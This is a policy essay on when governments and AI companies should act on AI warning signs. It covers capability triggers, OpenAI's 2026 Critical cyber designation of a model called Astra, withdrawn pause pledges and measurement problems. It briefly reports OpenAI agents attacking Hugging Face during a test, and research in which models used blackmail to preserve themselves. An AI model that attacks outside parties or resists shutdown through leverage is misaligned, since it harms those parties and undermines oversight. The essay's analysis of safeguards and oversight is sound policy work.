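The right trigger depends on the pace of progress. If task lengths doubled every three months, as might happen if AI sped up AI research, the 2.5-hour trigger would give only 18 months' warning, and the government needs 24. It would have needed to act when the horizon was about 38 minutes. The government can make the trigger safer by shortening its own delays. If the legislature approved the money in advance, the government would need only 20 months' warning, and with task lengths doubling every four months, it could wait until the horizon reached five hours.

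Planners who use triggers still have to forecast how long the warning will last. But that forecast covers about two years instead of several decades, and forecasters have been more accurate over such short periods. They have mostly underestimated how fast AI test scores would rise, which is a reason to set triggers earlier than the calculation suggests.

### OpenAI's trigger

OpenAI published its first safety framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023, partly to "develop lead times on safety and security measures". A later version, described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, has two thresholds. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical must also have them during development. OpenAI tested one of its own triggers in 2026.

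A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases the first model it treats as High for cybersecurity |
| July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face during a test |
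| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out that Astra is Critical |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

The day after it reached its conclusion about Astra, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), announcing that it was pausing any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. It also began to monitor all of Astra's tool use. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers would have access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities at first.

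But some of the safeguards were not ready. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that the company was still defining and building parts of its new security system on 18 August, and had kept many Astra workloads on hold until they met the new standard. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The first framework was meant to create lead time for this kind of work, but the first model to reach High was released only six months earlier.

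OpenAI could make up for the short warning by pausing, because it controlled the model. A pause gives a company time to finish its safeguards, but it doesn't stop competitors. A government would not have the option of pausing if it learned of similar abilities in a model that was already on sale or whose weights anyone could download.

The attack on Hugging Face also happened before any model had triggered the strictest rules. Astra took no part in it, and OpenAI had not designated any earlier model as Critical. OpenAI was not monitoring every training and test run in which models used tools. Based on later tests, it believes the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the attack. A trigger based on a model's capabilities may therefore come too late if a weaker model is running with too few safeguards.

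The attack also makes it harder to judge how much difference the trigger made, because OpenAI cites both the attack and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down its training. It might have taken some of the same steps without a Critical threshold.

Only 27 days passed between the first announcement and the release. OpenAI may have improved its safeguards quickly, or it may have set an easy standard for them. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision on whether the safeguards are good enough. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was also rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached the thresholds in it. There may be good reasons to revise the framework, but outsiders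 can rely on a trigger only if they know that the company will not change the response once the trigger is met.

### Promises that companies can withdraw

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it changed the commitment before reaching that trigger. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

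Anthropic's change is defensible if a pause by one company would let a less careful rival overtake it. But anyone whose plans relied on the pause lost that protection. The new rule also makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is probably when governments would have the least time to prepare.

The Business Times opinion article *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* claims that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for when their models needed extra caution, then moved those thresholds as competition increased. The Korea Times piece adds that the companies have no common benchmark. This makes it hard for a government to tell whether two companies' thresholds describe the same danger. A law could set both the threshold and the response, which is another reason to create legal powers before they are needed.

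### Triggers that nobody can measure

A trigger also fails if the measurement stops working before the threshold is reached. METR's time horizon was an obvious choice for a trigger because it had tracked AI progress for years. In May 2026, METR said its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A government that had set a trigger at 40 hours would have been unable to tell when AI systems reached it.

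In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) found that other measures can't easily replace it. He set out to forecast AI milestones, but after auditing the public evidence on 62 AI systems up to 12 August, he concluded that the data would not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. Only seven of the systems had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026, had no estimate of computing power. None of the 35 systems with openly available weights had a METR horizon.

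Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 (73%) came from METR's current programme. If METR's tasks shared a flaw, it would affect most of this evidence. A government that set three triggers based on METR's data might think it had three independent warnings when it had little more than one.

METR has also changed its test. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both versions, and found that a doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A planner who applies a trigger written for the old version to the new one could therefore get a different amount of warning. With only seven systems, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39, so it is too uncertain to use as an exact correction.

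Costa chose the 62 systems himself, so his percentages don't describe all AI systems. His paper is also a single-author preprint, and he couldn't see AI companies' private data. But a government that can't demand those data won't see them either. The remedies are fairly cheap. A government can specify which version of a test it will use, pay a second organisation to measure the same systems, and decide in advance what to do if the test stops working. It could treat the loss of a measurement as a trigger in itself, because tests often stop working when AI systems become too good for them.

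### Evidence that arrives too late

Some dangers may produce no signal early enough to act on. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) argues that experts will not resolve their most fundamental disagreements about AI until it is too late to change course. Irving, who was chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute, wants a pause in development now. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%, though he doesn't claim this figure is precise.

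Irving thinks such AI could arrive within two to three years but could also take 10 to 20, according to Reed's summary of an interview with him. Irving accepts that AI companies have plausible plans for keeping it under control. However, all the evidence for those plans comes from models that are still worse than people in important ways. If the methods that control today's models stop working once AI surpasses people, successful tests today would not reveal it.

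This is a strong argument against waiting for a trigger when the only convincing sign would be the catastrophe itself, but it applies less well to dangers that researchers can observe earlier. For example, OpenAI's tests before it released Astra found evidence that AI could find and exploit unknown security flaws without help, which people could have disagreed about for years. Governments can use triggers for hacking and still decide they need to act in advance against loss of control.

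Irving's argument also does not show that a pause is right. A pause would be very expensive, and its value depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether researchers would use the extra time to find better methods. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is far below 50% could accept that the answers will come too late and still prefer to pay for research and evaluators.

Even when a warning comes in time, people may not agree that it was one. In *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, Lovely lists several events that some people already counted as warnings, including research in which AI models resorted to blackmail to preserve themselves. He considers the attack on Hugging Face the clearest so far. But he points out that the public didn't yet know how OpenAI had prompted the models, and the prompts could show whether the models had cheated or taken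 their instructions too far. If governments had agreed beforehand that an AI system's attack on an outside company would trigger mandatory inspections, they could have started inspecting while investigators answered that question.

### The costs of preparing too early

A government that acts before it understands the technology may write rules for the wrong one. Ord notes that nine years before his essay there were no large language models. A detailed AI law from that time might barely apply to today's systems. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by regulating what a system can do instead of how it works, and by letting a regulator update the tests for those capabilities.

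Safeguards also cost money to run. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. The safeguards may be worth these drawbacks for a model that can break into well-protected systems. If a government had required the same safeguards for much weaker models, users would have faced most of the same drawbacks for little benefit.

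A false alarm can make people less willing to listen to the next warning. Ord expects some people to dismiss warnings about AI when 2027 passes uneventfully, because many news outlets presented the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. Some critics already reject the warnings, including Ball, whose *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls the danger of extinction a story the AI industry has imposed.

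This loss of trust can cancel out the benefit of an early warning. Suppose an alarm has a 20% chance of being right, in which case it would prevent a loss of 100. If it is wrong, governments become 25 percentage points less likely to respond to a later, correct alarm that could prevent the same loss. The first alarm prevents an expected loss of 20, but the damage to trust adds an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.25 × 100, which is also 20.

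A warning about something that then doesn't happen probably damages credibility less if it gave a probability and asked for something inexpensive. Someone who says that AI has a 20% chance of transforming the world within five years, and asks for more evaluators, has much less credibility to lose than someone who demands a halt to AI development because disaster is certain by 2027.
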